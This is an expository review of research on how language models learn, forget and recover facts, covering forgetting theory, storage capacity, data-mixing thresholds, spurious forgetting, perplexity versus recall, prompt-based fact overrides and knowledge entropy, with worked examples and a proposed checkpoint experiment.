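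Wang and colleagues developed a theory of this process for a simplified one-layer transformer. Their model stores a number for how strongly each word supports each answer. To make a prediction, it adds up the support from the words in the prompt, giving more weight to those that receive more attention.

Training pulls these numbers towards values set by how often each word appears with each answer in the current text, regardless of where the numbers started. If the text changes, those values change too, and associations from the old text fade even though nothing in the new text contradicts them. Names share parts, so training on a new person called John also changes what the model associates with "John" for every other John.

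Suppose 90% of the old biographies containing a certain first name mention "physics", compared with 10% of the new ones. Training on the new text alone pulls the association towards 10%. If a fifth of the training text is replayed old text, the association moves towards 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Replay therefore changes the level at which the association settles, as well as how fast it moves.

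Another common remedy is to penalise changes to important weights:

training loss = loss on new text + (k/2) × Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value before the new training, wᵢ its estimated importance, and k the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty slows forgetting without changing the outcome. A penalty of this form would normally change the outcome too. Their argument assumes that some of the weights that hold a fact have almost no estimated importance, so the penalty barely restricts how they change.

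They tested the theory on multi-layer models, which first learned about 100,000 people and then trained on 20,000 new ones. These are the results for a model with about 500 million parameters:

| Continued training | Old answers with the first token right | Old answers completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Before it began | 95.1% | 83.4% |
| New people only | 25.2% | 5.1% |
| With a penalty, three strengths | 12.6% to 23.2% | 1.2% to 4.5% |
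| 10% replay, one biography of every old person | 94.2% | 78.1% |
| 10% replay, two biographies of half the old people | 82.8% | 59.7% |

The penalty did not help, but a little replay preserved nearly everything. Replay also seems to have protected people who were not in it. If the model still got the first token right for 95% of the attributes in the replayed half, it must have got about 71% right in the other half, because the average was 82.8%. Without replay, it got 25.2% right.

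Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain how a model combines several name tokens into one person, which recall of a full name requires. The theory also predicts complete forgetting once training on new text has converged, but they stopped their runs too early to test this.

Ordinary pretraining shuffles old and new subjects together, so most facts get some replay and the end point should hardly move. In the theory, the stored associations still oscillate around that point because each batch contains only a small sample of the text. This oscillation could make a model temporarily lose a fact that keeps appearing, as happened in LMEnt.

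### How many facts fit

The collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment was not due to a lack of storage capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store by training on biographies of up to 20 million people. Excluding names, each person's attributes have about 2^47.6 possible combinations, so knowing one person's attributes perfectly takes 47.6 bits. They used each model's prediction errors to calculate how many bits it had learned.

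The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. This pattern held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. Even at 1 bit per parameter, Zucchet and colleagues' model could have stored about ten times the information needed to describe its 64,000 people.

The estimated capacity per parameter depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, which includes an estimate of 3.6 from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits for another small transformer, trained on random labels.

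Other text can reduce the useful capacity dramatically. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared or appeared only once. Their reported ratios imply roughly these capacities for the useful eighth, in bits per parameter:

| Training text | 100 exposures | 300 exposures | 600 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
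|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Seven-eighths other people | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| The same, with a marker before each useful biography | 0.5 | 1 | – | – |

The marker works like a website's name at the top of a page. Without being told to, the model learns to prioritize the text that follows the marker.

When the other seven-eighths repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the useful capacity did not fall at all, even though the useful biographies were just as far apart. The gap between exposures, on which Chang and colleagues base their learnability threshold, therefore cannot fully explain whether a fact is learned. Learning also depends on whether the text in between keeps presenting the model with facts it hasn't learned.

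### Abrupt thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on biographies mixed with real web pages and found that a model could learn almost nothing from the biographies until they made up a certain share of the text. With 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%.

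More training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The model had more than enough capacity to store them all, by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which the model fills limited space with whatever reduces its average error most. A small invented example shows how this works. Assume a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, and a training text with 10,000 common people who each appear 200 times and 20,000 rare people who each appear 100 times. Storing one bit about a person saves one bit of prediction error at each appearance, so it is worth 200 for a common person and 100 for a rare one. The text also contains web pages. The first patterns that a model learns from them are very valuable,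 but the value falls as it learns more. Let the next bit be worth 800/u, where u is the number of bits, in millions, that the model already uses for web text. If each person takes 47.6 bits, the best use of the space is:

| Parameters | Capacity, in bits | Used for web text | Common people stored | Rare people stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4 million | 4.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| 3 million | 6 million | 5.5 million | 10,000 | 0 |
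| 4 million | 8 million | 7.5 million | 10,000 | 0 |
| 4.5 million | 9 million | 8.0 million | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 5 million | 10 million | 8.6 million | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Storing all 30,000 people would take only 1.4 million bits, so even the smallest model has room for them. It stores none because web text is a better use of its space. If researchers removed half of the rare people and showed the other half twice as often, the model with 3 million parameters would store 20,000 people instead of 10,000.

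Gu and colleagues found this effect in practice. Their 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only 56% of the set, without reducing the biographies' share of the training text, the model recalled 39.8% of the facts in the full set. When they kept 62.5%, recall was almost zero.

The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. If the error on web text falls in proportion to M^−γ, where M is the model's capacity, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is proportional to:

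1 / M^(γ+1)

Gu and colleagues measured γ at about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. The exponent was 1.15 in models trained on biographies of people who appeared at different frequencies. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. On PopQA, larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could also generally answer reliably about subjects with fewer page views.

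The knapsack describes the best result a model could reach, but not how it learns during training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examined that process in small networks trained on 32 simple numerical tasks, with a rare task withheld for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared and forgot it before the next, while wide networks remembered what they had learned and kept improving. A wide network soon learns the common tasks so well that they produce only small updates, which do little to disrupt what it has learned about other tasks.

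Huang and colleagues then inserted new tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and their updates for different tasks conflicted less. If facts behave the same way, a small model may keep gaining and losing a rare fact that a larger one retains. This would not explain why LMEnt lost frequent facts.

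### Differences from real text

Every biography in these experiments states all of a person's attributes, so a name appears with each answer as many times as it appears in total. The experiments therefore cannot show whether co-occurrence matters more than mentions of the subject. Every sentence in Zucchet and colleagues' data also repeats the full name, while real articles use pronouns and descriptions. Allen-Zhu and Li tried more natural wording by having Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography, and capacity fell only slightly.

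Nearly all the attributes are also independent of one another. In real text, a model can often infer a person's nationality from their birthplace. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) separates such transferable rules from atomic facts, which a model has to store one by one. Most of the artificial biographies test only atomic facts, so they may exaggerate how much space a model needs to store real knowledge.

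The biographies in the main experiments also contain no errors or facts that change. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) gives 1,000 invented people conflicting biographies and another 1,000 consistent ones.

The abrupt thresholds depend partly on how uniform the biographies are. All the people in Gu and colleagues' main experiments are equally common and equally hard to learn, so their biographies all cross the threshold together. Wikipedia's facts vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect a less visible jump there. Average accuracy on real facts rises smoothly in LMEnt and OLMo, but each fact could still have its own threshold.

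## Whether a forgotten fact is erased

Training on new artificial biographies can severely damage a model's recall of earlier ones within a few hundred steps. Wrong answers alone don't show whether the earlier facts are gone from the weights or are still stored but no longer retrieved by the question. Experiments from 2026 suggest that much of what a model seems to forget survives, at least for a while. However, most of these experiments study training after pretraining, on a narrow set of new texts instead of the usual mixture.

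### What each account predicts

Erasure and loss of access have different consequences that researchers can measure:

| Measurement | If the fact is erased | If the model has lost access to it |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the answer | about the same as before the model learned the fact | still clearly higher |
| Passages needed to relearn it | as many as for a new fact of the same kind | fewer |
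| Later checkpoints, with no new passages about the fact | correct only by luck | may be correct again |

A fact can also be partly erased, and each measurement can be misleading. For example, a model recently trained on many birthplaces may give every city a higher probability after "was born in", including the forgotten birthplace. We therefore need to compare forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned.

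Finished models often fail to recall facts that they can supply in another context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually gave the answer when prompted with the article's text leading up to it. A fact counted as known only if the model also answered four separate questions, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were almost as likely to be encoded as common ones but much less likely to be recalled.

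Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once on either of two tasks, but counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. The article text may also help a model guess. Because the models had already finished training, the results can't show whether they could once recall the facts they missed.

### Twenty facts, one after another

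In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) followed facts from the moment a model learned them. They invented 20 facts, most of which contradict common knowledge (for example, a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C). They then trained Qwen3-4B, a finished model with 4 billion parameters, on one fact at a time, starting each round from the previous round's weights.

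In some runs, the model trained on a single statement of each fact, repeated in two formats. In others, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of new questions about the first 19 with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

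It would be natural to conclude that varied examples store a fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the type of text separately for the first fact and the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different first facts and three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on the first fact at the end:

| Text for the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
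|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Retention depended far more on whether the text for the later facts was varied than on whether the text for the first fact was. Varied text for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points on average, while varied text for the first fact changed it by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1).

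The repeated statements may have done more damage because they changed the model more, rather than because they lacked variety. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on different examples.

To look for traces of the forgotten facts, they tracked the log probability of a standard statement of each one. In the runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, but a median of 69% of the original gain in log probability remained. Of the model's 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact it had learned later. (The main text says "the newest written fact", but the appendix shows that the count includes any later fact.) The later facts seem to have displaced the earlier ones in the model's answers without removing all trace of them.

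The 69% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the probability of a whole statement rather than of the answer. The statement about Zorvathine could remain probable because the model still assigns high probability to the name and the style of the sentence, even if it has lost the temperature. A better measure would compare the probability of the true statement with that of the same statement containing a wrong answer. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the forgotten facts could be recovered.

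General damage to the model might also explain some of the failures. After the model was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on a small test of maths, general knowledge and following instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the prompt restated the facts, the model still answered 77.4% of questions that required it to use them, so it could still handle such questions. But this check used the runs with varied examples, while the 54 failures come from the runs with repeated statements.

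### Forgetting that undoes itself

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) reports that a tiny network, a small transformer and OLMo 2 recovered some forgotten facts without training on them again. The paper calls this spurious forgetting, a term from earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples restored lost abilities.

The tiny network learns to match keys with answers. A key stands for a question about a particular subject, and it combines a part μ that all the keys share with a part eᵢ that belongs to fact i:

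kᵢ = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × eᵢ

The shared part is like the wording that many questions have in common, and α controls how much of the key is shared. The first layer of weights, W₁, turns the key into an internal state. A normalisation step then scales every state to the same length, and a second layer scores the 32 possible answers.

Palit and colleagues first trained the network on two groups of 128 facts. The answers for group A came from one half of the vocabulary, and those for group B came from the other. They then trained it only on 128 new facts with answers from B's half. Recall of group A went through three phases:

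- **Collapse:** it fell to 17%.
- **Recovery:** it climbed back to about 56% as the network learned the new facts.
- **Erosion:** it declined slowly, to 51% after 5,000 steps.

The network's mathematics explains why the phases differ. If training changes the first layer by ΔW₁, the internal state for an old fact a moves by:

√α × ΔW₁μ + √(1 − α) × ΔW₁eₐ

The term with μ is the same for every old fact, so it produces a common shift, while the drift particular to each fact comes from the term with eₐ, which depends on that fact's own key.

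An invented example shows why only the drift erases anything. A model has learned that someone was born in Boston, and then reads about many people born in French cities. These are its scores for three possible answers:

| | Boston | Denver | Lyon | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new facts | 8 | 5 | 3 | Boston |
| After a common shift towards French cities | 8 | 5 | 9 | Lyon |
| After the common shift and drift | 4 | 5 | 9 | Lyon |
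| After drift, with the common shift removed | 4 | 5 | 3 | Denver |

If the only change is a common shift, the model still ranks Boston above Denver, and removing the shift restores the right answer. This no longer works once drift has pushed Boston below Denver.

At the low point of the collapse, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in its own half of the vocabulary for 93% of the facts in group A. Removing the part of ΔW₁ that acts on μ raised recall from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised recall from 55% to 91%, and drift accounted for the remaining loss.

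The shift reverses because of the normalisation step. Since every internal state has a fixed length, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part of the state that identifies a particular fact. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the fact-specific part. The shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of:

σ × (shared margin) − s × (individual margin)

The shared margin measures how much the common direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the network's current predictions, and the individual margin measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Early on, the fact-specific parts favour wrong answers, so the individual margin is negative and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts one by one, the individual margin becomes positive and training reduces the shift, which also lets the network recall the old facts again. When Palit and colleagues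 removed the normalisation step, group A never recovered.

No such force reverses the drift. When the researchers blocked the common shift throughout training, the collapse disappeared, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, no better than the 51% without the block. Replay, which mixed 16 of the old facts into every batch, raised the lowest recall for the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Resistance to a common shift may partly explain why replay in Wang and colleagues' biography experiment also protected facts about people who were not replayed.

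### From the tiny network to OLMo 2

Palit and colleagues then trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people, again dividing the possible answers into two halves. Further training on 500 new people, with answers from only one half, reduced recall of old facts whose answers were in the other half to 12%. Even then, the model ranked the correct answer first within its half for 86% of these facts. Subtracting the average change in the scores removed the sharp drop in recall, leaving only a slow decline.

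When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly from the start but did not collapse. The collapse therefore occurs only when the answers in the new text are concentrated in one region. It ended sooner when the model learned the new facts faster. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the low point came between steps 34 and 100, but always when the model recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts.

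For a model pretrained on real text, they used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which gave the correct answer for 87% of 422 real facts. They then trained it further on either 250 invented people with random employers, cities and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers started with the same token as an old one.

To remove the common shift, they compared each weight matrix with its value before this training and subtracted the strongest single direction of change. That direction made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they subtracted a random direction of the same size. Recall of the old facts was:

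| New facts | Step | No edit | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Recall partly recovered during training on the invented people, but during training on the products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never reverses it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets also differ in other ways. The edit still restored most of the facts hidden by training on the products, so a fact's failure to recover during training is poor evidence that it has been erased.

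The edit is a weak test of what the trained weights contain because it uses the original weights. If the researchers had subtracted the whole change, they would have got the original model back, with all its knowledge, whether or not training had erased anything. They therefore compared models at the same level of progress on the new facts. With the products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts when it knew 66% of the new ones, while the unedited model had recalled 72% at that level. So the edit does more than return the model to an earlier point in training. The rankings in the smaller models and the recovery during training on invented people still provide more direct evidence, because neither uses the original weights.

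In the same experiment, recall of the old facts also rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps, although the new text contained none of them. For every fact gained, the model had already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but had ranked a word that was not a possible answer even higher. Training on statements of fact made the model more likely to produce some answer, so it began to produce the ones it already ranked above the other answers.

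### How long the knowledge lasts

Knowledge that a model can no longer access can later be erased. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but could still interpret them in a passage for far longer, in some cases for hundreds of times as many training steps.

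Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss to random movements of the weights. If every training step pushes a weight in the same direction, t steps at a learning rate of η move it by about η × t. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the weight moves by only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady pushes and 1/η² for random ones.

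Their results for three learning rates matched this explanation. The time until the models stopped producing the omitted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until their internal representations of those rules broke down was proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the rules would take ten times as long to disappear from the output, but the internal representations would last a hundred times as long.

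They also tested relearning in a small model pretrained on English and French. Well before step 100 of further training on English alone, the model stopped writing French. If French returned to the training text before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately. Later, it was much less able to relearn French. If facts behave the same way, testing relearning just after a fact is lost could give a very different result from testing much later.

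Whether a forgotten fact is erased also depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, nearly eliminated forgetting by training small models on text they had generated earlier. This did not work when a model was close to its capacity, because it could then learn new material only by overwriting the old. A small model late in a long pretraining run may also be close to capacity, so results from models with more spare capacity could underestimate erasure.

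### Text that comes back

In ordinary training, a model can also begin to reproduce text it had seemed to forget. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, on Wikipedia passages with email addresses inserted, each appearing only once. At each of ten checkpoints, they gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced.

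Some addresses appeared in the model's output at one checkpoint, disappeared at a later one and then came back. Borkar and colleagues observed that this happened when the text the model trained on in between shared short token sequences, such as a first name, with the address.

They tested the effect of such overlaps on a different group, 177 addresses that a model did not produce soon after reading them but produced later. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, the models no longer produced 167 of the 177. Some of these would have disappeared anyway, because in a separate test of four addresses, the address emerged in only 35.7% of reruns with fresh text. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 would still have emerged, but only 10 did, so the overlap probably matters.

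An address that the model recalls again in this way may not have stayed intact in the weights. If the later text mentions another John, it strengthens part of the address again, so the recall comes partly from old memory and partly from new exposure.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) studied forgetting during pretraining more directly in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They used checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Amber model, and chose passages that each model had apparently read only once. They prompted the models with 32 tokens and counted how many edits were needed to turn the next 64 tokens of output into the original text.

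Between checkpoints, a passage became easier to reproduce as often as it became harder, with no overall trend, even though the models did not read it again. Duan and colleagues looked at passages that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 of the Pythia run but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and kept the best output. This recovered many of the passages, whereas drawing 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not. Adding noise did not recover passages that the model never learned to reproduce or had yet to read.

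The model seems to have been close to reproducing these passages at step 10,000, and a small random change to the weights was enough to make it do so. But it may have read them more than once. One of the published examples is an automatic reply from an Ubuntu chat channel, and another is a website's disclaimer. Such texts often recur with small changes, and the filter removed only those with a matching run of at least 30 tokens. Like most of the Hubble tests, the experiment also measures memory for text rather than for facts.

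### A test on pretraining checkpoints

None of these experiments included all three measurements on facts that a model lost during pretraining. The results may not carry over to pretraining, where a batch covers many subjects. Such a batch is less likely to push all the old answers in one direction than a set of biographies whose answers come from a restricted list. The common shift might therefore be smaller, and drift might matter relatively more.

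Made-up facts would make the cleanest test of relearning, because researchers can choose at random which ones the model learns first. Starting from a public OLMo checkpoint, they could proceed as follows:

1. Write 400 made-up facts of the same kind and randomly choose 200. Insert passages about these into the pretraining text until the model reliably answers questions about them.
2. Continue with ordinary text until it fails nearly all of those questions at several checkpoints in a row.
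3. Compare the log probabilities of the correct answers with those for the 200 facts it has never read about, using close alternatives to correct for changes that affect every answer.
4. Continue for several thousand more steps, and count how many answers in each group become correct without any new passages.
5. Insert passages about all 400 facts at the same rate, and count how many the model needs before it answers correctly.

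The advantage in relearning is then:

savings = 1 − (passages needed for a forgotten fact / passages needed for a new fact)

If the model needs 40 passages for a new fact and 10 for a forgotten one, the savings are 75%. If both need 40, and the other two measurements also show no difference, the earlier training has left no detectable trace of the facts. Because of Luo and colleagues' results, the researchers should start separate runs of step 5 at several delays after the model first fails, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 training steps.

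A second test, which would need no further training, could use the real facts that LMEnt lost, including those whose subject and answer had just appeared together more than 1,000 times. For each relation, such as a person's religion, researchers could calculate how each possible answer's score changed on average between two checkpoints, then subtract those changes from the scores for each lost fact. As a control, they could subtract random changes of the same size. If the correct answers returned to the top only when researchers subtracted the average changes, most of these losses would be due to a common shift. If the correct answers stayed below other answers of the same kind, a rival answer specific to each fact would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then check whether the rival's name had appeared with the subject in the chunks between the checkpoints.

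## What gains and losses mean for reliability

A user who asks about a lost fact gets a wrong answer, whether the fact is erased or the model only fails to retrieve it. Developers may not notice such losses because the metrics they usually watch during training are averages over all the text. Weakly held facts also affect how a model responds to corrections and to false statements in its prompt.

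### Perplexity can fall while recall collapses

Developers sometimes continue training a finished model on new documents to update its knowledge, and they often judge progress by the training loss or perplexity. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested whether these measures reflect what a model has learned. They collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages that describe or mention 100 people and places. They trained three assistant models on the January 2025 versions of these pages, which contain facts that the models' original training text lacked. After each epoch, they asked each model ten questions about each person or place and measured how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response.

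Perplexity fell steadily over ten epochs, but recall rose and fell. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, recall rose from 41% before the new training to a peak of 49% in epoch 2.

Mousavi and colleagues got a more extreme result from a longer run, in which they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages. Recall was about 30% before this training, peaked at 37% to 38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to between 20% and 23%, although perplexity never rose. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would have chosen a model that answered these questions worse than the original did.

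Some of the collapse may be a loss of the ability to answer questions at all. Within ten epochs, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell from 50% to below 30%, about what guessing would achieve. The model had been an assistant, but the new training used plain encyclopedia text. A model that responds to a question by continuing an article would fail the recall test even if it still held the facts.

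The setting also differs from ordinary pretraining in ways that make the size of the collapse a poor guide:

- **Repetition:** A typical pretraining run covers most of its text once, so the training loss measures predictions on text that is new to the model. By the hundredth epoch, perplexity mainly measures how well the model has memorised the pages.
- **Batch size:** Mousavi and colleagues used batches of two passages, compared with 2,048 in OLMo's pretraining.
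- **Trainable weights:** They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Here the additions were only in the attention layers, whereas earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers.

In any run, the training loss can fall even as the model forgets facts. Suppose one token in 1,000 completes a fact of the kind a test covers. If the log probability of every such token fell by 1, each answer would lose almost two-thirds of its probability, but the training loss would rise by only 0.001. If the average loss on the other tokens fell by 0.002, the training loss would still fall.

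### Overriding a fact through the prompt

A user can try to correct a model by stating the right answer in the prompt, without any training. Gottesman and colleagues used false answers to test how easily such a statement overrides what a model has learned. They took PopQA questions that the 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model had answered correctly at one or more checkpoints, and for each they collected up to 50 false answers that were of the right type and appeared with the subject somewhere in the corpus. A prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome and then begin the same sentence again. This edit succeeds if the model completes the sentence with "Rome".

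Gottesman and colleagues called a subject and answer strongly associated if they appeared together in at least 100 training steps, and weakly associated if they did so in 1 to 10. At the first checkpoint, step 10,000, between 58% and 78% of the edits succeeded, depending on how often the subject had appeared with each answer. After about one epoch, strongly associated pairs had become much harder to override. The editability of weakly associated pairs fell after the first epoch, partly recovered in mid-training and fell again towards the end.

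The high success rate at the first checkpoint is weak evidence that the model was giving up knowledge. It had learned few facts by then, and copying the last answer in the prompt would have given the same result.

Edits also worked better when the false answer had rarely appeared with the subject. This is surprising, because frequent co-occurrence might seem to make the false answer easier to insert. Perhaps when two names often appear together in the training data, the model learns how they are really related, which makes a false relation between them less probable.

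Gottesman and colleagues then counted each fact's "correctness flips", which are changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, across six checkpoints from the last two-thirds of training. They left out facts that never flipped. The more often a fact had flipped, the easier it was to override with a false statement in the final model, with a logistic regression coefficient (β) of 0.54. If β refers to one extra flip, each flip multiplies the odds of a successful override by e^0.54, or about 1.7. One more flip would then raise a 50% chance of success to 63%.

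Co-occurrence may explain part of this link, since weakly associated facts are easier to edit and may also flip more often. Comparing facts with equal co-occurrence counts would help show how much of the link co-occurrence explains.

Text in the prompt can therefore override an unstable fact more easily, whether that text is right or wrong. Suppose a model has only a weak association between a village and its district. A web page in the prompt can supply the right district, but a page with the wrong one will probably affect the answer just as much, and few users will know enough about the village to notice. Strong associations can be too hard to override. If a company replaces a chief executive who held the post for 20 years, a model may keep giving the old name even when the prompt contains the new one.

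Larger models do not necessarily resist false statements better, as Fouilhé and colleagues' tests with false capitals showed.

### Learning new facts late in training

Updating a model by further training may work less well if it starts from a late checkpoint. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, linked this to how widely a model spreads its use of the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers computes:

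FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x represents the current token, K and V are weight matrices, and f is a simple non-linear function. The term f(xKᵀ) gives one coefficient for each row of V, and the layer sums the rows, weighted by their coefficients. Kim and colleagues call the rows memory vectors.

They averaged the size of each coefficient over 2,000 passages of training text and converted the averages into shares, pᵢ, that sum to 1. Knowledge entropy is the sum of the following quantity over all layers:

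layer entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In a layer with four memory vectors and equal shares, the entropy is 1.39. If one vector has 85% and the others have 5% each, the entropy is 0.59, the same as if the layer used 1.8 vectors equally. A low value means the same few vectors dominate across the text as a whole.

Knowledge entropy fell throughout the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. To test the consequences, Kim and colleagues trained checkpoints from different stages further on 205,000 medical abstracts, with each of Chang and colleagues' fictional passages inserted ten times. Later checkpoints learned the fictional facts less well and lost more accuracy on six general tests of areas such as science and common sense. Checkpoints from about the middle of pretraining gave the best final results.

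Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. However, any two quantities that change steadily during a run will be highly correlated, so an experiment that changed the weights is more informative. Kim and colleagues rescaled the weights behind the least active half of the memory vectors in the final checkpoint. Raising the vectors' activity to about the layer's average or above generally improved both learning and retention, while setting it to half the average made both worse. The altered model still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, so low entropy is at most part of the problem.

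Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can show a similar pattern. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned on a set of conversations, the later one did up to 3% worse than the earlier one at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, the science test. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show this decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

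Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to growing sensitivity, where a weight change of the same size does more damage later in pretraining. Suppose longer pretraining raises a model's score from 60 to 62, but fine-tuning then lowers the score by 8 points instead of 5. The score after fine-tuning falls from 55 to 54.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the falling learning rate causes much of this sensitivity. At a high learning rate, each step is too large for the model to settle where the loss rises steeply on all sides. In theory, halving the rate doubles the steepness that training can tolerate. Two of the models studied, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sensitivity stayed flat during that period and rose sharply once the rate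 began to fall. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

Developers can limit the damage to some extent. Rofin and colleagues found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of a model's general abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. The 1-billion-parameter models pretrained with stronger weight decay did better after fine-tuning at all three pretraining learning rates tested, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best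 afterwards.

### Why effectivity tells a different story

Chang and colleagues found no such disadvantage for late checkpoints. Effectivity, the immediate rise in log probability after a model trains on a passage, was no greater late in pretraining than early on, and they reported no clear decline. Kim and colleagues used nearly the same fictional passages and the same family of models, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in training and measurement.

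Effectivity measures only the peak gain soon after an exposure. Kim and colleagues measured learning at the end of a run of about 1,600 steps, after part of each gain had faded. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint both gain 3.0 in log probability, but the early one keeps 35% of it and the late one 25%. Their effectivity would be equal, but the final gains would be 1.05 for the early checkpoint and 0.75 for the late one. Chang and colleagues' runs at a constant learning rate fit this explanation, because verbatim memories faded fastest at the late checkpoint.

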